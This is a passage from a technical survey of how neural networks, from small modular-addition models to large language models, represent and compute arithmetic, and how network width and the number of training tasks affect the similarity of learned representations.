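Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock, as originally described, doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza networks and looked at the inputs to the first layer of units after attention. In both, the inputs for a given frequency formed the Pizza's flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation.

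Their explanation concerns the units' offsets. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle. A first-layer unit receives

cos(w·a + φ) + cos(w·b + ψ),

where φ and ψ are the offsets for the two inputs. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the inputs to the layer form a disc. If they are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of the torus.

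The two algorithms are closely related, and the offsets can determine which one's scores a network produces. Suppose each ReLU unit contributes to answer c with weight cos(w·c + φ + ψ), and there are many units with evenly spread offsets. If φ = ψ throughout, the scores are proportional to |cos(w·(a − b)/2)| · cos(w·(a + b − c)), the Pizza's formula. If φ and ψ are independent, the first factor averages out to a constant, which leaves the Clock's formula. A network can therefore produce the Clock's scores without multiplying its inputs in the way the original description requires.

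Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the distributions of offsets in 703 networks of each type, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distributions for networks with constant and with normal attention were about 0.03 apart. Both were between 0.17 and 0.20 away from the distribution for MLPs that receive the two inputs side by side instead of added together. These MLPs learned the torus.

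The same work also contains evidence against treating the two attention settings as equivalent. The distance between them on Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label a very strong difference in their own table. Neither of the older measures separates every pair of networks, but the two groups still differ on average. All five people who wrote the Chinese-remainder account also worked on this paper, so it isn't an independent check.

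Work from 2026 partly supports this picture but doesn't settle the argument. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent random offsets adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as its hidden layer widens. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for networks built from square waves as well as cosines. Both proofs use hand-chosen weights, so they show that the method works but not that training must find it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still treats multiplication as the sign of a true algorithmic solution, and looks for products of a term from a and a term from b inside image generators trained on the task.

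### The same algorithm with a similarity of zero

Similarity scores can be zero even for networks that, by these accounts, use the same algorithm. Suppose two networks for the 12-hour dial both use the Clock, each with a single circle, but the first has frequency 1 and the second has frequency 5. They give the same answer to every question and follow the same three steps, yet the CKA between their embeddings is zero. The nearest neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 in the first network and 7 and 9 in the second, so mKNN with k = 2 is also zero.

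Multiplying every number by 5, modulo 12, turns one embedding into the other, and after this relabelling both scores are 1. McCracken and colleagues use the same kind of relabelling to compare units with different frequencies. The two networks have the same solution if relabelling doesn't count as a real difference. The difference matters for transferring a layer from one network to the other, but probably not for understanding how small networks add.

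Real networks use several circles, so they would usually fall between these extremes. With 59 numbers there are 29 distinct frequencies. If two networks each learned four frequencies chosen at random, they would share about 0.55 on average. If the circles were all the same size, the expected CKA between the networks' embeddings would be about 0.14, even if both used the same algorithm on every circle.

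The reordering task has the reverse problem, because identical scores could come from matrix products or from cosets. McCracken and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over universality to comparisons at different levels of abstraction. They give the example of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which two programs can implement with different data structures while following the same strategy. Most of the modular-addition networks they studied share a strategy in this sense, but two runs of the same small network can use completely different frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that dissecting one of those two networks isn't enough to understand the other.

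## Whether large language models use the same algorithms as small networks

Unlike a network trained only to add modulo 59, a large language model learns to add while learning to predict text of every kind. Since 2024, several groups have analyzed the part of such models that does ordinary addition, in which sums don't wrap around (36 + 59 is 95).

Like the small networks, GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, has to learn a vector for each number. It processes text as tokens, and each whole number from 0 to 361 has a single token. The token for 36 does not contain a 3 or a 6, and nothing in it shows that 36 comes after 35.

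### Circles in the number vectors

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for waves in the vectors that GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, uses to represent numbers. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit. Other language models had similar waves.

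Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a formula to the vectors that represent numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In this formula, the vector for a number a is a linear map of nine values: a itself, plus the cosine and sine of 360°·a/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, as in the Clock. The value a adds a straight direction, which stretches the circles into a helix, the shape of a spring.

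Ordinary addition needs something like that line because all four periods divide 100, so 19 and 119 sit at the same point on every circle and differ only in their positions along the helix. A network that adds modulo 100 could do without the line.

Different language models also use the same periods. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the 63 strongest frequencies agreed perfectly across all the models it compared. Similarities among numbers matched better between models than similarities among random word pieces did, although the Phi models matched the others less well. Small modular networks, by contrast, can learn completely different frequencies from one run to the next.

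Model size probably doesn't explain this agreement. Addition modulo a prime favors no frequency, because multiplying every number by 5 gives back the same task, but decimal text lacks this symmetry. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained system they examined, including GloVe and FastText, two sets of word vectors that predate large language models. They also found these peaks without using any weights, by counting how often each number occurs in the training text.

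Fu and colleagues also prove that a peak doesn't guarantee a usable feature. Suppose a network stores each number n as r + B·m, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m is n/2 rounded down. If B is 0.01, the even numbers below 100 are stored as values from 0 to 0.49 and the odd ones as values from 1 to 1.49, so a single threshold separates them. If B is 10, the stored values are 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on, and no single threshold tells even from odd much better than guessing. The peak at period 2 is equally high in both cases.

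This happened in real networks of about 300 million weights that Fu and colleagues trained on identical text. They used a linear classifier to read the last digit from each network's number vectors. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, scored no better than guessing, although its peak at period 10 was higher than the transformer's. The classifier also failed on the transformer when they replaced every number in its training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, though the transformer's peaks remained.

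Model size mattered little when the data, the architecture and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) were all suitable. In models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, a classifier could read a number's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the model's vectors. This is good evidence that the models share a representation of numbers, but it doesn't establish that they add in the same way.

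### From two helices to a sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark used *activation patching* to test whether the models use the helix. They ran a model on a prompt such as 36 + 59 and saved the hidden vector for 36. Then they ran it on a prompt with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the saved one, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 95 rose. They could also insert the helix approximation instead of the full vector.

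In GPT-J, the full vector raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the layer where it worked best. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The vector's leading principal components, a standard statistical summary, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. GPT-J therefore seems to use the circles when it adds.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the rest of the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer. On the circle of period 10, for example, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 95 and every other number that ends in 5.

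A small part of the model performs most of this computation. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' combined effect. About 1% of the neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

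They could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that the model multiplies coordinates, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b. But in small networks, this step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. Both methods start with numbers on circles and end with scores that depend on the angle of the sum, so the evidence fits a wider family of methods than the Clock alone.

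The fit also varies between models. The sum's helix had the least causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, even though that model was the most accurate at addition (98.0%, against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B). Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama3.1-8B's MLPs, which multiply two sets of values together, may explain the difference. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use at the same time.

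### Rough size and last digit

Zhou and colleagues had earlier described addition as two tasks, estimating the size of the answer and working out its remainders. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, which raised its accuracy to 99.74%. Then they filtered its layers' outputs to remove either the long waves or the short ones, which have periods of about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | Accuracy after removal from attention | From MLPs | From both |
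|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes were consistent with the two roles. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was right. Without short waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues also examined models that they hadn't trained further. They found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2. The internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed, so they could check only those models' errors, all of which were multiples of 10. Such errors are weak evidence for waves, because any method that handles the last digit separately, including column addition on paper, can produce them.

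Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLP neurons with more interpretable features, then traces which features influence which others on a single prompt.

For 36 + 59, one path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". A parallel path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", through a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its answer, the output described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the traced paths.

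The addition-table feature is also active in text with no visible sum. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, the volume number was 36 and the year before the first volume was 1959, so the model predicted the year 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs the addition it is labeled with.

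"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" does not give the share of Haiku's addition that the two paths explain. It reports that its method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even then the method captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model selects the numbers to add.

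### One algorithm or many rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic arithmetic operations. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which sounds incompatible with a Clock. Each heuristic is a simple rule in a neuron that raises the scores of some answers. For 226 − 68, one such neuron in Llama3-8B raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to different patterns, and together these neurons give 158 the highest score.

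Their evidence came mainly from the following measurements on Llama3-8B.

- **Which parts matter.** They replaced the activity of everything outside a small circuit with its average. The circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems that it normally gets right.
- **What the neurons do.** They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule. A neuron qualified if its activity overlapped sufficiently with the pattern that the rule predicts.
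- **Whether the rules matter.** Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other problems suffered less.

The 96% measures how well Nikankin and colleagues located the computation, not how well the rules explain it. The remaining 9% of neurons had no clear pattern. The categories also came from people looking at plots, as the researchers acknowledge.

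Many of these rules could come from reading a helix. Suppose a ReLU unit receives cos(3.6°·(s − 95)) − 0.8 from the circle of period 100, where s is the sum. It switches on for sums from 85 to 105. It also switches on for sums from 185 upwards, unless the straight-line part of the helix lowers its input. Another unit receives cos(36°·(s − 95)) − 0.9 from the circle of period 10 and switches on only for sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call these two separate heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call them two readings of one helix.

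McCracken and colleagues describe the units of small networks trained on modular arithmetic in much the same way, as responding to numbers that lie close together on a circle. Haiku's "near 92" and "ends in 5" features also fit this description. A method that looks for separate features would probably split a circle into such pieces even if the model used it as a whole, so tracing Haiku's features can't settle whether they are parts of a helix.

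Some disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a larger mechanism. Outside addition, the helix in GPT-J did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation are unique to it. A shared helix with different rules for each operation would fit both sets of findings.

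The accounts also differ on which layers do the addition. In the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained further, attention layers supply most of the information about the last digit, whereas in GPT-J, MLPs build the sum. Both accounts may be right, since they come from different models and different interventions. If so, two language models can divide addition differently between their attention and MLP layers.

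### The same network trained only on addition

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, without first training it on general text. The size and architecture stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on text first. Accuracy was 94.44%, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained network, and the short waves were missing from both the number vectors and the layers' outputs. The network trained only on addition estimated the size of the answer and was often off by one.

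The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million weights, reached 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch. It reached 100% from all five seeds when it used frozen number vectors from a model trained on text and all its other weights started at random values, so good number vectors made up for its small size on this task.

Small networks learn the waves from modular addition alone, and Fu and colleagues found in 2026 that networks can also learn them from ordinary addition, depending on the tokens. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that training on general text is crucial for the waves therefore now looks too broad.

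If a tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits, a network adding 123,456 and 500,789 has to produce 245 as the last token of the answer, because 456 + 789 = 1,245 and the 1 carries over. This is addition modulo 1,000, and networks trained on such problems developed circular representations of numbers. When each number was a single token, several strategies could work, and the representations varied with the optimizer. Training on a narrow task can therefore produce the same kind of number vectors as training on general text, if the task contains a modular problem.

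### Circuits in small and large language models

GPT-J differs from a modular network in both size and breadth. Comparing Pythia models with each other comes closer to isolating size, because they have a consistent architecture and were trained on data in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023). In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using four simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

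The most detailed comparison uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the model with 160 million weights, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy the other name. Another group of heads lowers the score of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads expected to carry out each step, then compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could contribute to the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the full effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. This held in models with up to 2.8 billion weights, so the steps were largely the same across a 17-fold difference in size. However, the smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition.

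The components that carried out the algorithm were less stable than its steps. Even within one model, some heads lost their role during training and others took it over. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A match between circuits therefore means that the same kinds of heads do the same jobs, though in different numbers and places.

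These tasks were easy enough that nearly all the models performed about equally well, so the capacity argument gives no reason to expect size to change the solution. Tigges and colleagues warn that they studied only one family of models, and that harder tasks allow more algorithms and might show a different trend. The result from Fu and colleagues covers far larger models, but it concerns the vectors that represent numbers, not the steps that use them.

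Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation, in both Haiku and a smaller model. Haiku used more of the same features for both versions than the smaller model did, especially for English and Chinese, which don't share a writing system. This suggests that some computations become more general as models improve, though the two models may differ in more than size.

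### How far the findings transfer

Studies of small networks gave researchers a good hypothesis about large ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked in models with billions of weights for the Clock, an algorithm known from a one-layer transformer, and found that the models use circular representations of numbers. But they could not have predicted from the small networks which periods the circles would have, how the models track the size of a sum, or which layers compute it, so they had to measure these in the large models.

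How well a small network represents a large one depends on its training as well as its size, so size alone is a poor guide to which networks are worth studying. A small model trained on general text shares much of its circuitry with larger models from the same family, at least on easy tasks. But a network as large as GPT-2-XL, trained only to add, can fail to learn features that the same architecture learns from text.

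The small and large models also need to split numbers into tokens the same way to be comparable. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit as a separate token, so it needs extra steps to assemble a number, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions might not hold for such models. A closer small-scale counterpart may be the transformer in Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. It performs ordinary addition on numbers with many digits, and they verified its whole circuit, including the rare cases. None of the studies described here verified addition in a general language model to that standard. Fu and colleagues examined the number vectors of newer models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is the newest model in which any of these studies traced the steps of addition.

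A large model also has to work out that a sum is needed. When Haiku completes the citation from *Polymer*, it has to connect a volume number with a founding year before it can add. Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how it does this. Studying a network trained only on addition can't help answer that question, because every input it receives is already an addition problem.

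## Experiments that vary network size and the number of tasks

To separate the effects of network size and the number of tasks, researchers change one at a time. They train the same architecture at several sizes, or on more or fewer tasks, and then compare networks that started from different random seeds.

### Wider image classifiers

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 13 widths. The networks within each group differed only in their random seed. A unit in these networks is a filter, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. The narrowest networks had 16 filters in the first layer and 128 in the last, and the widest had 448 and 3,584.

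Morcos and colleagues compared the networks using a weighted version of CCA. Ordinary CCA gives equal weight to every direction it compares, but some of these directions account for very little of a layer's activity and kept changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They therefore weighted each direction by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. If two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted similarity is 0.74, compared with a plain average of 0.5.

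Wider networks were more alike by this measure. The comparison used 128 randomly chosen filters from each network's last layer. If anything, this should have exaggerated the distances between the widest networks, since it left out most of their filters.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA, using ten networks at each width. As the networks got wider, the CKA between them approached 1, and early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later ones. Finding the trend with CKA matters because weighted CCA did poorly in another of their tests. They took networks that differed only in their random seeds and, for each layer of one, looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while weighted CCA did so 11.1% of the time, about the same as guessing in a ten-layer network.

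They also found that narrow networks became more similar to the widest ones as their width increased, but were generally still more similar to other networks of their own width. This fits Vyas and colleagues' finding that most of the difference between narrow and wide networks is the same across random seeds.

The effects of width and accuracy are hard to separate, because the wider networks were also better classifiers. Across pairs of networks, Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and CCA distance. Width might make networks more alike only by making them better at the task. They also note that their result is consistent with the infinite-width limit, so some of the similarity could come from the averaging over units described earlier.

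Training labels also affect how similar networks of the same size become. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on a fixed set of shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Both groups reached nearly zero training loss, and early layers were equally similar within each group. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than the memorising networks, which resembled each other no more than they resembled the networks trained on true labels.

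Another experiment used 200 networks with the same architecture, trained at various learning rates. The networks formed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, although they all had similar training losses. Networks of the same size with similar training losses can therefore still differ.

### Block structure

More capacity can also make networks less alike. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets, which have shortcut connections that add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Some of their CIFAR networks had the standard width and up to 164 layers, while others had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard width. They trained each configuration with ten different random seeds.

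Nguyen and colleagues first computed the CKA between every pair of layers within a single network. In the larger networks, a long run of layers, mostly in the later part of the network, had nearly the same representation. These layers form a bright square when the scores are plotted on a grid, so the researchers call this pattern the *block structure*. It appeared in every seed of the wide and deep networks they examined, although its exact size and position varied.

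They then compared networks trained from different seeds. A 38-layer network of standard width had no block structure, and its layers matched those of a network trained from another seed in much the same pattern as they matched each other. In the wide and deep networks, layers outside the block were somewhat similar across seeds, but those inside it were highly dissimilar.

The block structure depends on how large the network is relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, the block structure also appeared in narrower networks. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred categories instead of ten, it appeared only in deeper networks. A network that is large for one task may therefore not be large for a harder one.

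The pattern comes from the first principal component of each layer's representation, the direction along which the vectors vary most. Inside the block, this component accounts for most of the variation and passes from layer to layer with little change. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it, the block structure almost disappeared.

CKA is very sensitive to such a component. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components of two layers, each written as a pattern across the test inputs and scaled to length 1, and λᵢ and μⱼ are their variances, then

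CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

Suppose two networks each have a representation with two components. One component has a variance of 1 and is identical in both networks, and the other has a variance of 9 and is unrelated between them. The CKA between the two representations is 1/(81 + 1), or about 0.01, but it would be 1 without the larger component.

A large difference in CKA may therefore be weak evidence about how the networks classify images. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's representation and found that its accuracy improved little from one layer to the next inside the block. They could also delete some of these layers with little loss of accuracy, which was not true of networks without a block structure. But each layer in the block still transforms its input nonlinearly rather than just copying it.

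### Why more width can have both effects

The results on block structure are compatible with the earlier ones on width. Networks without a block structure were similar across seeds. Nguyen and colleagues also found similarities between wide and deep networks of equal accuracy, where layers matched at about the same relative depth. The large differences occurred inside the block, which appeared when a network had a lot of capacity relative to its training data.

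The classifiers in the two earlier studies may not have reached that size, since they had only about ten layers, far fewer than the deepest ResNets. But Morcos and colleagues trained networks with up to 3,584 filters in the last layer, so the number of filters alone can't determine when the block structure appears. They also compared only the last layer and would have missed a block that ended before it.

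The choice of measure probably matters too. In the example with two components, CKA is about 0.01, but weighted CCA is 0.25 if each component has its own unit. Weighted CCA weights the components by their standard deviations, 3 and 1, while CKA in effect weights them by their squared variances, 81 and 1. Disagreement on a dominant component would therefore lower weighted CCA less than CKA. The three studies don't show how much of the difference in their results comes from the measure and how much from the networks.

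The most likely explanation is that width makes networks more alike in the features that the data and the task determine, but also gives them more freedom in whatever the data leave undetermined. The experiments with fewer training images support this, as does the earlier argument that a larger network has more solutions to the same training problem, unless something else rules them out.

Whether a network gains capacity through depth or width also affects its outputs. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 deep, narrow CIFAR-10 networks with 100 shallower networks that were twice as wide. The groups had the same average accuracy, but they differed on individual images far more than two groups with the same architecture did.

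On ImageNet, wide and deep networks had small but statistically significant differences in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 categories. Wide networks were more accurate on categories such as buildings and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%), and deep networks were more accurate on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). Two large networks can be equally accurate overall and still have slightly different strengths.

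### Combining small networks to match a large one

Even if wide networks resemble each other, they may not contain the features that narrow networks learn. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) tested this by trying to rebuild one network's features from another's. They trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on MNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences are related. They also trained narrower versions of each network with the same number of layers.

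A wide network has an advantage over a narrow one because it has more features. To remove this advantage, Duzgun and colleagues trained many narrow networks from different seeds and pooled their last-layer features, using enough networks to have at least as many weights in total as the wide one. The number of weights between two layers is proportional to the square of the width, so this takes about 64 networks if each is an eighth as wide. The pool then has about eight times as many features as the wide network.

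Duzgun and colleagues used linear regression, with a small penalty on large coefficients, to predict each of the wide network's features from the pooled ones. The error is 0 if the pooled features reproduce every feature exactly and 1 if they do no better than predicting each feature's average. Two wide networks with different seeds can't reproduce each other's features perfectly either, so the researchers used the error between two such networks as a baseline.

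Pooled networks half as wide reproduced the wide network's features well, but those an eighth or a sixteenth as wide did so much worse than another wide network did. Before training, pooled narrow networks could capture the wide network's random features, so the gap must arise during training.

In the reverse test, a wide network also couldn't fully reproduce the features of much narrower ones, whereas a pool of other narrow networks reproduced them better. So the large network doesn't simply contain the small solution, at least if the later layers can combine features only linearly.

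Narrow networks seem to miss some useful features that the wide network learns, and to learn some extra features of little value. A linear classifier trained on the pooled narrow features was less accurate than one trained on the wide network's features. The wide network's high accuracy depended on the part of its features that the pool couldn't reproduce. Adding the part of the narrow features that the wide network couldn't reproduce did not improve performance.

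We would expect this result from the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues when small networks can't express the best solution. It also suggests that small networks are less useful as a guide to large ones, because even a large collection of them misses features that matter. But the result concerns only the last hidden layer, and moderately narrow networks did not have this problem.

### Varying width and difficulty separately

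The largest of these experiments uses recurrent networks, and it is the one that Yamins and Nayebi cite in support of the contravariance principle. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks, with 50 seeds for each of 68 combinations of task and setting. The four tasks come from neuroscience:

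- **Flip-flop:** remember the last nonzero input on each of several channels.
- **Delayed discrimination:** decide which of two pulses was larger, when a delay separates them.
- **Sine wave generation:** produce a wave with a requested frequency.
- **Path integration:** keep track of a position from a series of speeds and directions.

For each task, training stopped shortly after the loss reached a fixed threshold, so the networks being compared performed about equally well. This avoids the problem with accuracy in the image experiments.

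Huang and colleagues compared the networks' behaviour, dynamics and weights. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the loss varied between seeds. To compare dynamics, they fitted a matrix to each network that predicts its next hidden state from recent ones, then measured the distance between two networks' matrices after the rotation that best aligned them. To compare weights, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance between the weights.

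They also estimated how large the distance in dynamics would be between two networks that worked in the same way, by comparing two halves of one network's recorded activity. Those distances averaged about a tenth of the distances between separately trained networks. The 50 networks for a task therefore had different dynamics, despite their similar losses.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Loss on longer trials |
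|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Penalty that favours simpler weight matrices | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's features from the random ones it started with. Widening a network under the usual settings tends to weaken feature learning. Huang and colleagues therefore used μP, the parameterisation described earlier, to keep feature learning roughly constant while they increased the width from 64 to 256 units. On the flip-flop task, they also tested 12 widths between 32 and 512.

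With the usual settings, the results were mostly the same, except on the flip-flop task. There, the widest networks learned features much more weakly, and their dynamics were less alike. Extra width can therefore make networks diverge if it also changes how they learn.

The evidence that wider networks have more similar weights is weaker than it appears in the table. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights in the recurrent matrix. If every weight differs by 0.1 between two networks with 64 units, the distance is 6.4, and dividing by 4,096 weights gives about 0.0016. With 256 units, the distance is 25.6, and dividing by 65,536 weights gives about 0.0004. The score falls by a factor of four even though the weights still differ by 0.1.

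The measure of behaviour is also limited, because two networks can have the same loss on longer trials and still make different mistakes. The result for dynamics is the most convincing of the three, because it held for all four tasks at equal training loss, and also when Huang and colleagues trained networks to predict a chaotic system.

To vary difficulty, they kept the networks at 128 units and increased the number of channels, up to 32 in the flip-flop task. In delayed discrimination, they also tried a longer delay and a second output that indicated how far apart the two pulses were. All these changes made the dynamics more alike but the weights less alike.

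Huang and colleagues suggest that the weights end up more spread out on harder tasks, even though such tasks should have fewer solutions, because learning them forces the weights to move further from their random starting points. They found that the weights did move further on harder tasks. When they strengthened feature learning without changing the task, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike.

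This also makes the effect of difficulty harder to interpret. The dynamics might become more alike because fewer solutions remain, because the networks learn features more strongly, or both. Adding channels mostly adds copies of the same task. Requiring the network to report the size of the difference as well as its direction is closer to adding a new task, but Huang and colleagues tested this only in delayed discrimination.

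The trends also don't carry over reliably to static representations. Huang and colleagues used SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards directions with little variation, to compare these representations and found no uniform effect of width or difficulty. They argue that a recurrent network computes through changes in its state over time, which SVCCA ignores. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) had already found that both SVCCA and CKA grouped networks trained on the same task by their architecture. So for recurrent networks, convergence in dynamics is not good evidence of convergence in representations.

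### One, two or three tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tests breadth more directly. Park trained transformers to answer questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified each city by an arbitrary number and never included its coordinates. One training example gives 769 as the distance between cities 865 and 4879. Besides finding distances, the seven tasks included finding angles, calculating the areas of triangles and deciding whether two line segments cross. Since every answer depends on the cities' coordinates, a single internal map would be enough for all seven.

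Networks trained on a single task learned very different representations. Those trained on distance arranged the cities in thread-like structures, those trained on angles on a surface, and those trained on compass directions in separate clusters. For most tasks, a linear map could still recover the cities' coordinates from the representations. CKA varied considerably even between networks trained on the same task with different seeds.

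Park then trained networks on two or three tasks and compared those that had no tasks in common. Their representations were much more alike than those of single-task networks. In layers 4 to 6, the average CKA reached about 0.85 with two tasks and stayed there with three, while in layer 3 it kept rising. Networks trained on several tasks also varied less from seed to seed.

A simplified example shows how networks with no shared tasks could end up with the same representation. Suppose the north–south and east–west positions of cities are uncorrelated and equally spread out. A network that only has to decide which of two cities is further north needs the north–south coordinate, and one that only has to decide which is further east needs the east–west coordinate. If each network stores only the coordinate it needs, the CKA between them is 0.

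Suppose one network learns both of these tasks, while another learns to decide which city is further north-east and which is further north-west. The networks share no task, but each needs two coordinates, and one pair is a rotation of the other. If each network stores its two coordinates at the same scale, the CKA between the networks is 1. Adding more tasks about direction would not rule out any more representations. Something similar might explain why a third task made little difference in most of the layers Park measured.

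Poor performance doesn't explain the differences between the single-task networks, because they were about as accurate on their own tasks as the others. The one exception was the line-crossing task, which networks could learn together with any other task but not alone, and Park left it out of the averages. He also found that representations settled within roughly the first 15% of training, so stopping training too early probably doesn't explain the differences either.

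Park describes these results as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, since he did not test whether different architectures converge. The experiment's design also makes convergence more likely, because all the tasks depend on the same cities and the same two coordinates. Networks trained on tasks that need unrelated information might not converge.

A network with a shared map may still not apply new information to all its tasks. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on examples that included 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the new examples involved angles, the network could also use these cities in the other tasks to a significant extent, but when the examples involved distances, it could use the cities only for distances. Tasks that had produced similar representations in separate single-task networks tended to transfer better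 to each other.

### Which cause the experiments isolate better

The experiments isolate the effect of width better than the effect of the number of tasks. Researchers can change width without changing the data or the task, and Huang and colleagues also kept the final loss and the strength of feature learning roughly constant. Their results suggest that width itself can make separately trained networks more alike, at least in their dynamics.

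The effect of breadth is harder to isolate because breadth combines several factors. Park comes closest to isolating the effect of adding tasks, but in only one artificial world. Still, training on a single task was enough to make representations differ in his experiments, and adding a second task reduced the differences without increasing network size, so small size isn't the only source of variation between solutions.

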